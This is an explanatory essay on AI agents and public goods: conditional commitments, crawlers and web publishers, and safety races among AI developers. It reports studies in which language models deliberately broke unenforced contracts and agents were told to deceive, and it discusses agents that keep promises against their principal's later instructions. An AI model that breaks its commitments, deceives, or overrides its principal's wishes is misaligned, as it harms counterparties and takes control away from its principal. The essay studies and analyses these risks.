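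## Agents that bind their principals to conditional promises

An assurance contract makes each pledge depend on how many people sign. AI agents could make more detailed promises, because one agent can read another's code to find out what it will do. For example, they could make conditional commitments, which bind a party to cooperate if specified others have bound themselves to do the same. In theory, such commitments can get even selfish parties to pay for a public good without a tax. But an agent that keeps its promise may have to act against what its principal later wants.

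### Programs that read each other

Suppose two people have £1 each, and every £1 given to a shared fund pays 60p to each of them. Each ends up with £1.20 if they both give and £1 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver has 60p and the other has £1.60. Each person does better by keeping the pound, whatever the other does, so two loyal agents that choose separately will both keep their principals' money.

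Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets the players submit computer programs instead of choosing directly. Each program can read the other before it acts. Both advocates could submit this one:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: give £1
otherwise: keep £1
```

If both do so, the texts match and both people give. If one advocate submits anything else, the other program keeps its pound, so the one that deviated gets at most £1 instead of £1.20. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, which makes this a program equilibrium. The two people have to trust the computer to run the programs it showed them, but they don't have to trust each other.

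A stray space in one copy is enough to make both programs keep their pounds. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a more robust program. It gives with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by giving, so the chain lasts about 100 steps on average, and every program along it then copies the gift. An advocate that always kept its pound would receive a gift only 1% of the time and end up with about £1.01 on average, compared with £1.20 if both gave.

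A program can also look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to build agents that can cooperate without identical code and never cooperate with an agent that defects. The approach is hard to apply to ordinary software, though. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

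### What conditional promises can achieve in theory

A "folk theorem" is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Tennenholtz proved one for programs, covering every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a commitment folk theorem for two-player games. Each player may choose a device that fixes their response to the other's device, or may decline to commit. The same range of outcomes is then possible in equilibrium. Their model also avoids the circularity that arises when two people each promise to cooperate if the other does, which leaves open whether either will.

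Tennenholtz's theorem applies to any number of players, including those in the thousand-person fund. Each person can always keep their own £1, whatever the others do, so any outcome that leaves everyone with at least £1 can be an equilibrium. In one such outcome, all thousand people give. In another, 100 people give and end up with £1 each, while the other 900 have £2. Nobody giving is also an equilibrium. Conditional promises make full cooperation possible, but the agents still have to settle on it over the other equilibria.

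### A thousand programs

To get everyone to give, each program could check the other 999 and give only if all of them contain the same rule. A single refusal would then leave everyone with £1 instead of £10. The threat to withdraw from the fund over one free rider is believable because each program has already bound its principal and must carry it out. An advocate that can read these programs will see that refusing would cost its principal £9.

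Like an assurance contract that needs every signature, this arrangement fails if one of the thousand agents runs an outdated version. Oesterheld's approach tolerates differences in code, but its simulations multiply in a group. With three programs, each simulation that doesn't stop starts two more, so each must stop at least half the time to ensure that they all end. With a thousand programs, each would have to stop at least 99.9% of the time. Since a program stops by giving, it would give almost unconditionally, and free riders would run little risk of losing others' contributions.

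*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) offers a version for larger groups in which all the programs use the same random numbers, so the simulations can stop together. The paper also proves that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Committing first to stay out

These results assume that everyone submits a program at the same time. Suppose instead that one agent can bind its principal to keep the pound, and prove it has done so, before the others write their programs. If the others still give only on condition that all thousand people give, they end up with £1 each. If they require gifts only from one another, they get £9.99 each. They therefore do better to go ahead without the outsider, who ends up with £10.99, 99p more than by joining.

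| People who commit first to staying out | People left to give | Each giver ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £10.00 | – |
| 1 | 999 | £9.99 | £10.99 |
| 500 | 500 | £5.00 | £6.00 |
| 899 | 101 | £1.01 | £2.01 |
| 901 | 99 | Nobody gives, so £1.00 | £1.00 |

Every agent would like to be among the early refusers. If commitments take time to verify, more than 900 agents may lock in a refusal before they discover how many others have. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar danger in bargaining. Two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either could see the other's commitment.

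An agent could make its refusal revocable and promise to join after all if too few others did, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this invites exploitation. Other agents in the fund, seeing that this one was willing to give way, would stick to their own refusals and leave it to pay.

The group can protect itself by committing first. If 999 programs already make their gifts conditional on everyone giving, and nobody can change them, the last person loses £9 by refusing. A platform could also collect sealed programs and open them all at once, so that no program could respond to an earlier refusal. But an agent could commit outside the platform, for instance by signing a contract that requires its principal to pay somebody £20 if the principal ever gives to the fund.

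A platform might therefore have to control which agents people can use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an agent as a game. In one example, two parties choose bargaining agents, and one can add a tool that strengthens its position. Banning the tool raises their total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the party that would have used it from 3.90 to 3.85. That party would not agree to the ban unless the other compensated it, so the platform needs the authority to impose it.

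### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for everyone who delegates a decision to it, following a plan that it publishes in advance. In the thousand-person fund, the plan could be to contribute everyone's pound if all thousand people delegate, and otherwise to contribute nothing. Delegating to this mediator never leaves anyone worse off. If some people don't delegate, those who did keep their pounds, as they would have with a loyal advocate anyway. Each advocate also has to read only one plan instead of 999 programs.

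A mediator could be useful on roads, where a navigation service already chooses routes for many drivers. On the two roads between suburb and city, it could send half its users along the wide road and half along the narrow one, then switch the two groups the next day. But a driver who declined to use it could take the faster narrow road every day. The mediator could threaten to send all its users down the narrow road if anyone declined. But with a thousand drivers, at least one would probably decline each day, and the mediator would have to carry out the threat.

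### Can language models design these agreements?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting six language models to cooperate. The models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four games, including a three-player public goods game. Before playing with a mediator or a contract, each model proposed one and the group voted on the proposals. The contracts set payments between players that depended on what each player did.

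In this table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average payoff with all six models | Average payoff after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
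| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The models cooperated mainly out of self-interest, which is good news for loyal advocates. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. But the groups had only two or three members, so each member's consent mattered far more than it would in a group of a thousand.

Promises written as programs require agents to understand one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) gave language models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models probably do better, but even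 a small error rate matters in a large group. An agent that judged each program correctly 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of judging 999 programs without a mistake.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs and revise them over ten rounds after seeing their opponents' code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in simulations where the more successful types spread, the repeated prisoner's dilemma could end with only cooperative agents or only deceptive ones. In a second game, agents that maximised their own score took over.

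Agents may not need to read code if they can describe their strategies in words. In Glass's tournament, nine written strategies took turns deciding whether to split a sum with another strategy or take it all. A language model read both descriptions and worked out each decision. The winner shared with any strategy that would share with it, and eight of the nine strategies, including its own copy, shared with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the one that always shared gave it anything.

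Glass points out that unconditional sharing helps those who take. Some of Glass's strategies therefore did not share with unconditional sharers, although this punishes the most generous participants. Unconditional giving would also help refusers in the thousand-person fund. If 200 people gave unconditionally, a person whose refusal caused the other promises to lapse would end up with £3 instead of £1.

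### Do they keep their promises?

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on catering contracts that nothing enforced. Each model acted as customer or supplier over 11 simulated weeks, with instructions to maximise its own gains. Its partner kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, typically because it withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived.

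A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches, which also suggests that incompetence was not the main cause. Telling the models not to be the first to break the contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%, though this often reduced their own returns substantially. A loyal advocate with no such instruction would also break a promise whenever doing so benefited its principal, so others could not rely much on its signature without enforcement.

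Enforcement by code helped in an experiment in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of identical models had to cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the right colour for each move. On some boards, each player needed chips that only the other had. The players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for one model to 94% for another.

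On boards where the players needed each other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract that a program carried out automatically, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted at each move. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the additional trades they needed, apparently because they relied too heavily on the contracts.

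Automatic contracts were less useful to players who could manage alone. On boards where only one player needed help, the contracts raised that player's average reward by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so an agent loyal to the stronger player would have had little reason to sign one.

### Should a loyal agent hold its principal to a promise?

Suppose Ana's agent promises that she will give £1 to the fund on Friday if the other 999 people do. On Thursday she tells it to keep the pound. If the others can no longer withdraw, obeying her saves her 99p. But if their agents had known that hers would obey, they would not have relied on its promise, and the arrangement would have failed. Ana would have ended up with £1 instead of £10. She is better off with an agent that can bind her, for the same reason that borrowers get better loans when they cannot cancel their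 repayments.

On the other hand, Ana may have lost her job since the agent made the promise, or learned that the fund is badly run. The agent may have misunderstood what she wanted, and a binding promise would stop her from correcting the mistake. An agent can also make thousands of small promises in a day, which together could commit much of her future income. A loyal advocate serves its principal's interests as the principal sees them, but by Thursday Ana sees them differently than when the agent made the promise.

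The case for binding her is strongest when she chose it herself. She could authorise the agent to commit up to £50 a year and require it to ask her before promising more. If the agent puts the pound in escrow when it makes the promise, it doesn't have to disobey her to keep it. On Thursday she could dismiss the agent or forbid any new promises, but she couldn't get the pound back unless the others failed to pay. The other agents would only have to check the escrow account instead of predicting whether her agent would resist her.

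Escrow is less useful for promises about long-term behaviour, such as emitting less for twenty years. Few people could deposit enough money to guarantee that, so the promise would need a contract with penalties and a court to enforce them.

### What agency and contract law allow

The law on human agents draws a similar line between future acts and promises already made. In common-law countries, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though the principal may owe damages for breaking that promise. But revocation does not cancel contracts the agent has already signed with authority. Someone who hasn't heard about the revocation can often hold the principal to later contracts too, because the agent still appears to have authority.

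Other agents should rely more on a contract that Ana's agent has signed than on code that makes it give next month, because she could replace the agent before then. A bare promise to make a gift is usually unenforceable in common-law countries, but a promise made in exchange for other people's promises can be binding.

A principal cannot revoke some of the powers they grant, mainly those that protect someone else. A borrower may give a lender the power to sell a house if the loan goes unpaid, and cannot withdraw that power just before the sale. A public goods fund might work the same way. Once everyone had signed, each member would owe the others £1, and a trustee would have an irrevocable power to collect it. A member's own agent probably could not hold such a power for itself, because it has no interest of its own to protect.

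An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law generally treats what it does as an act of the person or company using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The UN's commission on trade law took a similar approach in its 2024 model law on automated contracting.

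Courts have been reluctant to let companies avoid responsibility for what their software does. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price. The court decided whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by looking at what that side's programmer knew when writing the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither case involved an agent that ignored an instruction to withdraw from a deal.

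Consumers in the European Union generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract they made online with a business. A fund that fell under such a rule could not count on its members' promises until the withdrawal period had passed.

Future rules might also require that users can always stop their agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that online platforms should have to admit certified AI agents if, among other conditions, the user can revoke the agent's access. An agent that kept using Ana's account after she told it to stop would fail this condition, but if it had already paid her pound into escrow, it could stop at once without breaking its promise.

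## AI crawlers and the open web

An agent that can make contracts for its user can also read the web for them. Much of the web is close to a public good, and AI systems now do a large share of the reading. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of the world's websites, saw automated requests overtake human ones on its network in May 2026, more than a year earlier than it had forecast (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*).

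### How free pages paid for themselves

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that copy websites automatically. Site owners allowed this because search engines sent them visitors, some of whom saw adverts or bought subscriptions. Wikipedia has no adverts, but some of its visitors donated or began to edit. Nobody had to negotiate this exchange, because both sides gained from it and an owner who gained nothing could ask the search engine not to crawl the site.

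The exchange was already getting worse for websites before AI. Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, estimates that getting the same traffic from Google became almost ten times harder over a decade as Google changed its results pages.

AI has further weakened the exchange in which websites let crawlers copy their pages and get visitors in return. A training crawler copies pages so that a developer can train a model on them, and has no way to send a visitor back, as PPC Land points out. Answer engines, such as chatbots that search the web and the AI Overview summaries in Google's search results, look up pages and write answers from them. They usually link to their sources, but few users follow the links. A personal browsing agent opens a page to get something for its user, then reports what it found. The site serves the page as usual, but nobody sees the adverts or the appeal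 for donations. Crawling triggered by users' actions grew more than fifteenfold in a year, according to Search Engine Land's summary of Cloudflare's 2025 data.

### Why a loyal agent skips the adverts

Suppose a local news site spends £80 on an investigation that a thousand people want to read, and each visit earns it 10p from advertising. The article is worth 30p to each reader, but each would pay 10p to avoid the adverts. Someone who visits the page therefore gains 20p, while someone whose agent fetches the text gains 30p. The site breaks even if 800 people visit. If everyone uses an agent, the site earns nothing and drops the next investigation, so each reader gains an extra 10p on this article but loses the 20p they would have gained from visiting the next one.

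A loyal agent would still fetch the text. A visit costs its user 10p if the site would survive anyway and gains them 20p only if the visit keeps the site going, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of saving the site is above one in three. With a thousand readers, that chance is almost always far lower. The agent couldn't help by loading the adverts either, because advertisers pay to reach people.

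### Server load now

Any number of people can read an article, but a server can handle only a limited number of requests at once. Server capacity is therefore a common resource, and heavy crawling can slow a site down for everyone.

Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, explain why crawlers are expensive for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. People tend to read the same popular pages, so the foundation stores copies close to its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. In 2025, bots made 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view caused, on average, about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person's.

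In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The service lets people search Wikipedia's underlying database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out during the outage. The foundation called these agents rogue, but loyal agents could cause the same congestion, since each would ignore the delay it imposed on other users.

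Server load is the easier problem to solve by bargaining. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, and that sites may charge agents less if the agents explain their visits. With the hints, a crawler can skip unchanged pages, which saves both sides money. But these deals do little to pay for writing the pages.

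### Fewer visitors

According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Anthropic's crawlers requested 286,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back to websites in January 2025, and 38,000 that July. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's figure at 484, while the figure for Perplexity, an AI search company, rose from 111 to 4,049 between January and October.

These ratios are a poor guide to the harm. They miss some visitors, because sites can no longer see when someone arrives from a ChatGPT link. Cloudflare has also published two series for Google that don't match. Above all, the ratios count how often a company copies pages, which can be far more or far less often than it uses them in answers.

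Studies of what people click are more informative. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link to one of the summary's sources just 1% of the time. The difference between pages with and without summaries remained after the researchers allowed for the type of question and individual habits, but summaries might still appear more often when people don't need to click.

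*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment run in January and February 2026 on 1,065 Americans who had installed a browser extension. The extension hid AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it. Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches.

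Wikipedia has lost a smaller share of its search traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German and French. After Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic is American, so if the whole fall happened there, American visits fell by 12% to 14%. Google disputes how the study measured visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The data end in December 2024, and the summaries have probably become more common since. They appeared in 18% of searches in the 2025 panel and 42% in the 2026 experiment.

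Some publishers report much larger losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme. Reddit, whose posts Google's summaries often cite, may have benefited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after exposure to the summaries.

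### Less new material later

Wikipedia recruits its donors and editors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in a draft plan that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, which is about one donor for every 200 readers and one editor for every 5,500. People satisfied with an AI summary probably wanted a single fact and were less likely than most to donate or edit, so contributions may fall more slowly than visits.

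*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) sampled 5,000 important articles in eight languages. In the year to March 2026, they received 26% fewer views than in 2016–19. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. Villa thinks AI is probably the largest cause, but also mentions social media, apps and changes to Google search.

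The number of new Wikipedia editors began to fall before chatbots became popular. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, although total edits rose by 37%.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost contributions because programmers now ask chatbots instead. Answers on the site are public and help anyone with the same problem, while a chatbot answers privately. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. The quality of posts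 did not change significantly, so the site seems to have lost good questions as well as trivial ones. Payments from AI companies to Stack Overflow would not bring these questions back, because people posted them to get help.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may copy which pages, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a small study in which six of the seven AI bots that visited a site followed the file, as promised. The paper's own, much larger study found that bots were less likely to obey stricter rules and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Some bots also use false names, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

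Personal agents have a better excuse than crawlers for ignoring robots.txt. Perplexity has argued that when a user asks for a page, its software is acting for that person, not crawling the web. The argument has some force, since nobody expects a browser or screen reader to check robots.txt. But it would exempt the very agents that give users a page's content without showing them its adverts.

Cloudflare can go further and refuse a crawler's requests. In July 2026 it announced that it would block AI training bots by default from pages with adverts, starting on 15 September (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). A default helps because developers can usually find similar material elsewhere if only one site blocks them. Google is harder to block because it crawls the web for both search and AI training, and few sites can do without appearing in its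 search results. Southern reports that most publishers block AI-only crawlers completely but the main search crawlers only in part.

### Charging for access

If a site can block AI agents, it can charge them for access. In the news example, the site could charge each reader's agent 8p. A thousand payments would cover the £80, and each reader would gain 22p, which is 2p more than with the adverts. People would not bother to approve an 8p payment for every article, but their agents could do it for them.

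Cloudflare is trying to build such a market. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that lets a site charge for any page, dataset or software tool. The service was still in a closed trial in October 2026. A flat price per crawl is crude because one copy might serve one person or millions. Cloudflare began moving away from that model in July, according to PPC Land. Its alternative pays publishers for each use that AI companies report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). A company that reports fewer uses pays less, so it has an incentive to underreport, just as an advocate has an incentive to understate what a public good is worth to its principal. Publishers would need a way to audit the reports.

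Sites could also sell access together. Reddit, Yahoo and other companies launched a standard called Really Simple Licensing in September 2025. Sites use it to state their terms in a form that software can read, and an associated collective can negotiate for many sites at once, so AI companies don't have to deal with millions of owners. But a site can stay out and offer similar material more cheaply, so the collective is strongest when its members have information that nobody else does.

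### Opting out of AI summaries

The UK's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI summaries, and in December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Google's use of publishers' content. Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would restore many visits, because a summary based on other sites would still appear.

Their results suggest how strong this effect could be. Suppose that ten similar sites cover a topic, that people search for it a thousand times, and that a summary appears as long as at least one site allows it. Without a summary, the ten sites share 610 clicks. With one, they share about 380 clicks on ordinary results, and the sites that allow the summary share about 30 more from its links.

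| Other sites that allow the summary | Your visits if you allow it | Your visits if you opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 61 |
| 1 | 53 | 38 |
| 9 | 41 | 38 |

In every row, a site does better by allowing the summary, so all ten sites allow it and get 41 visits each. They would each get 61 if they all opted out. If there were seven sites or fewer, the last site would prefer to opt out once the others had, so an agreement among them could hold. A site with information that nobody else has doesn't need an agreement, because opting out alone would raise its visits from 410 to 610.

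Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators also consider rules on the design of the page, for instance requiring much more prominent links to sources. Such rules would not depend on each site's decision to opt out.

### What the courts decide

Bargaining over access also depends on who holds the legal rights. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases that training AI on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. One of them warned that training could often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works. In December 2025, federal judge Sidney Stein ruled that robots.txt was not the kind of technical barrier that US copyright law forbids people to bypass. Under that reading, a site that wants protection needs a barrier that actually blocks crawlers, or a different legal claim.

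Stein also oversees the *New York Times*' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in December 2023. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation submitted a brief in that case. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) presents the brief as a compromise between the two sides. The foundation accepts that training can be fair use but argues that chatbots must obey the licences of the pages they fetch, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). The distinction makes economic sense, because an answer written from a freshly fetched page is more likely to replace a visit to it. But Wikipedia's licence requires credit, not payment, so a victory would mainly produce links, which few people click.

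### What closing the web would cost

A gate turns a page from a public good into a club good. Suppose a student values the news article at 5p and doesn't mind adverts. She would have read the article when adverts paid for it, but she would not pay the 8p fee, even though letting her agent read it would cost the site almost nothing.

Researchers and archives can also lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. In August 2025 Reddit restricted what the Internet Archive could save, because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archived copies. Petrillo and Müller warn that limits aimed at abusive bots can affect everyone who reuses Wikipedia's content, because those bots are hard to distinguish from others.

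Small publishers may get little of the money because, as Agarwal and Sen point out, they lack the bargaining power that large ones have to negotiate licences. Blocking could also make AI answers worse. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Crawlers that respect these requests therefore collect less of the reliable material.

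### Do AI answers widen access?

AI answers may let more people benefit from what is already on the web. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content in some form, over three times as many as read it on the site, but that figure is a rough guess based largely on Google's share of the search market. A better argument is that AI can make content available in more languages. Henner notes that Hindi Wikipedia has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and an AI system can explain an English article in Hindi to someone who can't read English.

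AI can also replace some of the material that people stop writing. It can often solve a programming problem by reading the documentation and testing the code, without an old answer from Stack Overflow. But it can't report on a council meeting that nobody attended or recorded. The case for paying sources is therefore strongest for first-hand information. Paywalls protect this kind of information least well, because once one person has paid to read a fact, others can repeat it.

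Wikipedia rules out a paywall because it would defeat the project's purpose. "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not," Petrillo and Müller write. The Wikimedia Foundation instead sells AI companies faster and more convenient access, and its customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* argues that these deals come uncomfortably close to enclosing a shared resource. But the articles remain free, so companies can still copy them without paying.

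A compulsory levy on AI companies would remove that option without closing any pages. Many European countries already charge a levy on devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money to artists. A similar levy for the web would need a law and a formula for dividing the money among millions of sites. Each site would have a reason to exaggerate how much AI companies use its pages.

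## Safety standards among AI developers

The companies whose crawlers copy the web also decide how carefully to train and test their models. Caution can delay training and use more computing. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, because an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

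Suppose a month's delay costs a developer £1 billion and lowers the chance of a worldwide disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would do £10 trillion of harm, the delay is worth £10 billion to the world. But a developer worth £100 billion can lose no more than that, so the delay is worth only £100 million to its shareholders. Since this is less than the delay costs, an agent loyal to the shareholders would advise against it.

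Caution is therefore partly a public good, but a developer that pauses alone may let a more careless rival take the lead, whereas a country that cuts its emissions helps the climate even if others do nothing.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

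Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, and each team can either take full precautions or cut its safety level to 80%. This table shows one team's expected result, multiplied by 100.

| Your safety level | Rival's safety level | Your result if e = 1 | Your result if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50 | 75 |
| 80% | 100% | 54 | 70 |
| 100% | 80% | 32 | 59 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 60 |

If the rival takes full precautions, cutting yours raises your chance of winning from 50% to 68%. When e is 1, only your own success counts, so your result rises from 50 to 54 (80% of 68). Cutting is also better if the rival cuts. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both teams cut precautions and end up with 40, when they could have had 50 by keeping them.

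When e is 0.5, each team does best to take full precautions if the other does, and to cut them if the other cuts them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Trustworthy information about the rival's precautions could be enough to persuade both teams not to cut them. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information does not help without an enforceable agreement or a penalty.

Teams that can choose any safety level may move in small steps. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a share 1/n of the time with n teams. The two effects balance when

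es/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams and μ at 1, their safety level falls to 50% when e is 1 and rises to 100% when e is 0.5.

| Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
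| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is higher in the second row because the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, its safety level can be at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Above that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader. AI advisers that accurately estimated rivals' progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, even though each served its own developer well.

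These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner and a safety effort that always slows development. Some safety research also makes AI systems more useful.

### Sharing the winnings

Developers would also be less tempted to cut corners on safety if the winner gained less. Under a windfall clause, they promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack add such a clause to the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Their clause works like an assurance contract and takes effect only if every rival signs.

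If all the firms pledge their whole windfall, each gets the value it places on the donations whether it wins or loses, so none gains by taking risks to win. With two firms, μ at 2, e at 0.5 and capabilities known during the race, the clause cuts the chance of disaster from 23% to zero. Without the clause, each firm expects a result of 58 out of 100, so it should sign if it values a donated pound at 58p or more.

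The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. When e and μ are both 1, each firm expects only 17 out of 100 without the clause, so a donated pound needs to be worth only 17p to the firm for the clause to be attractive.

A firm that already knows it is ahead may still want to sign the pledge. Suppose its lead is only large enough for a safety level of 50%, and it values a donated pound at 60p. If every firm pledges 62.5% of its windfall, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken. Its expected payoff, including the value it places on the donation, rises from 50% of the windfall to 75%. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the pledge would have no reason to sign.

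Only a handful of developers are leading, so collecting every signature is more realistic than in a group of a thousand. But a new competitor could appear after the others had signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce its promise in court. A clause that shares only profits would also do little if developers or their governments mainly wanted power or military advantage.

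### What the companies have promised

Anthropic published the first corporate framework for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

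Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The version in force since July contains three promises that depend on competitors.

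| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
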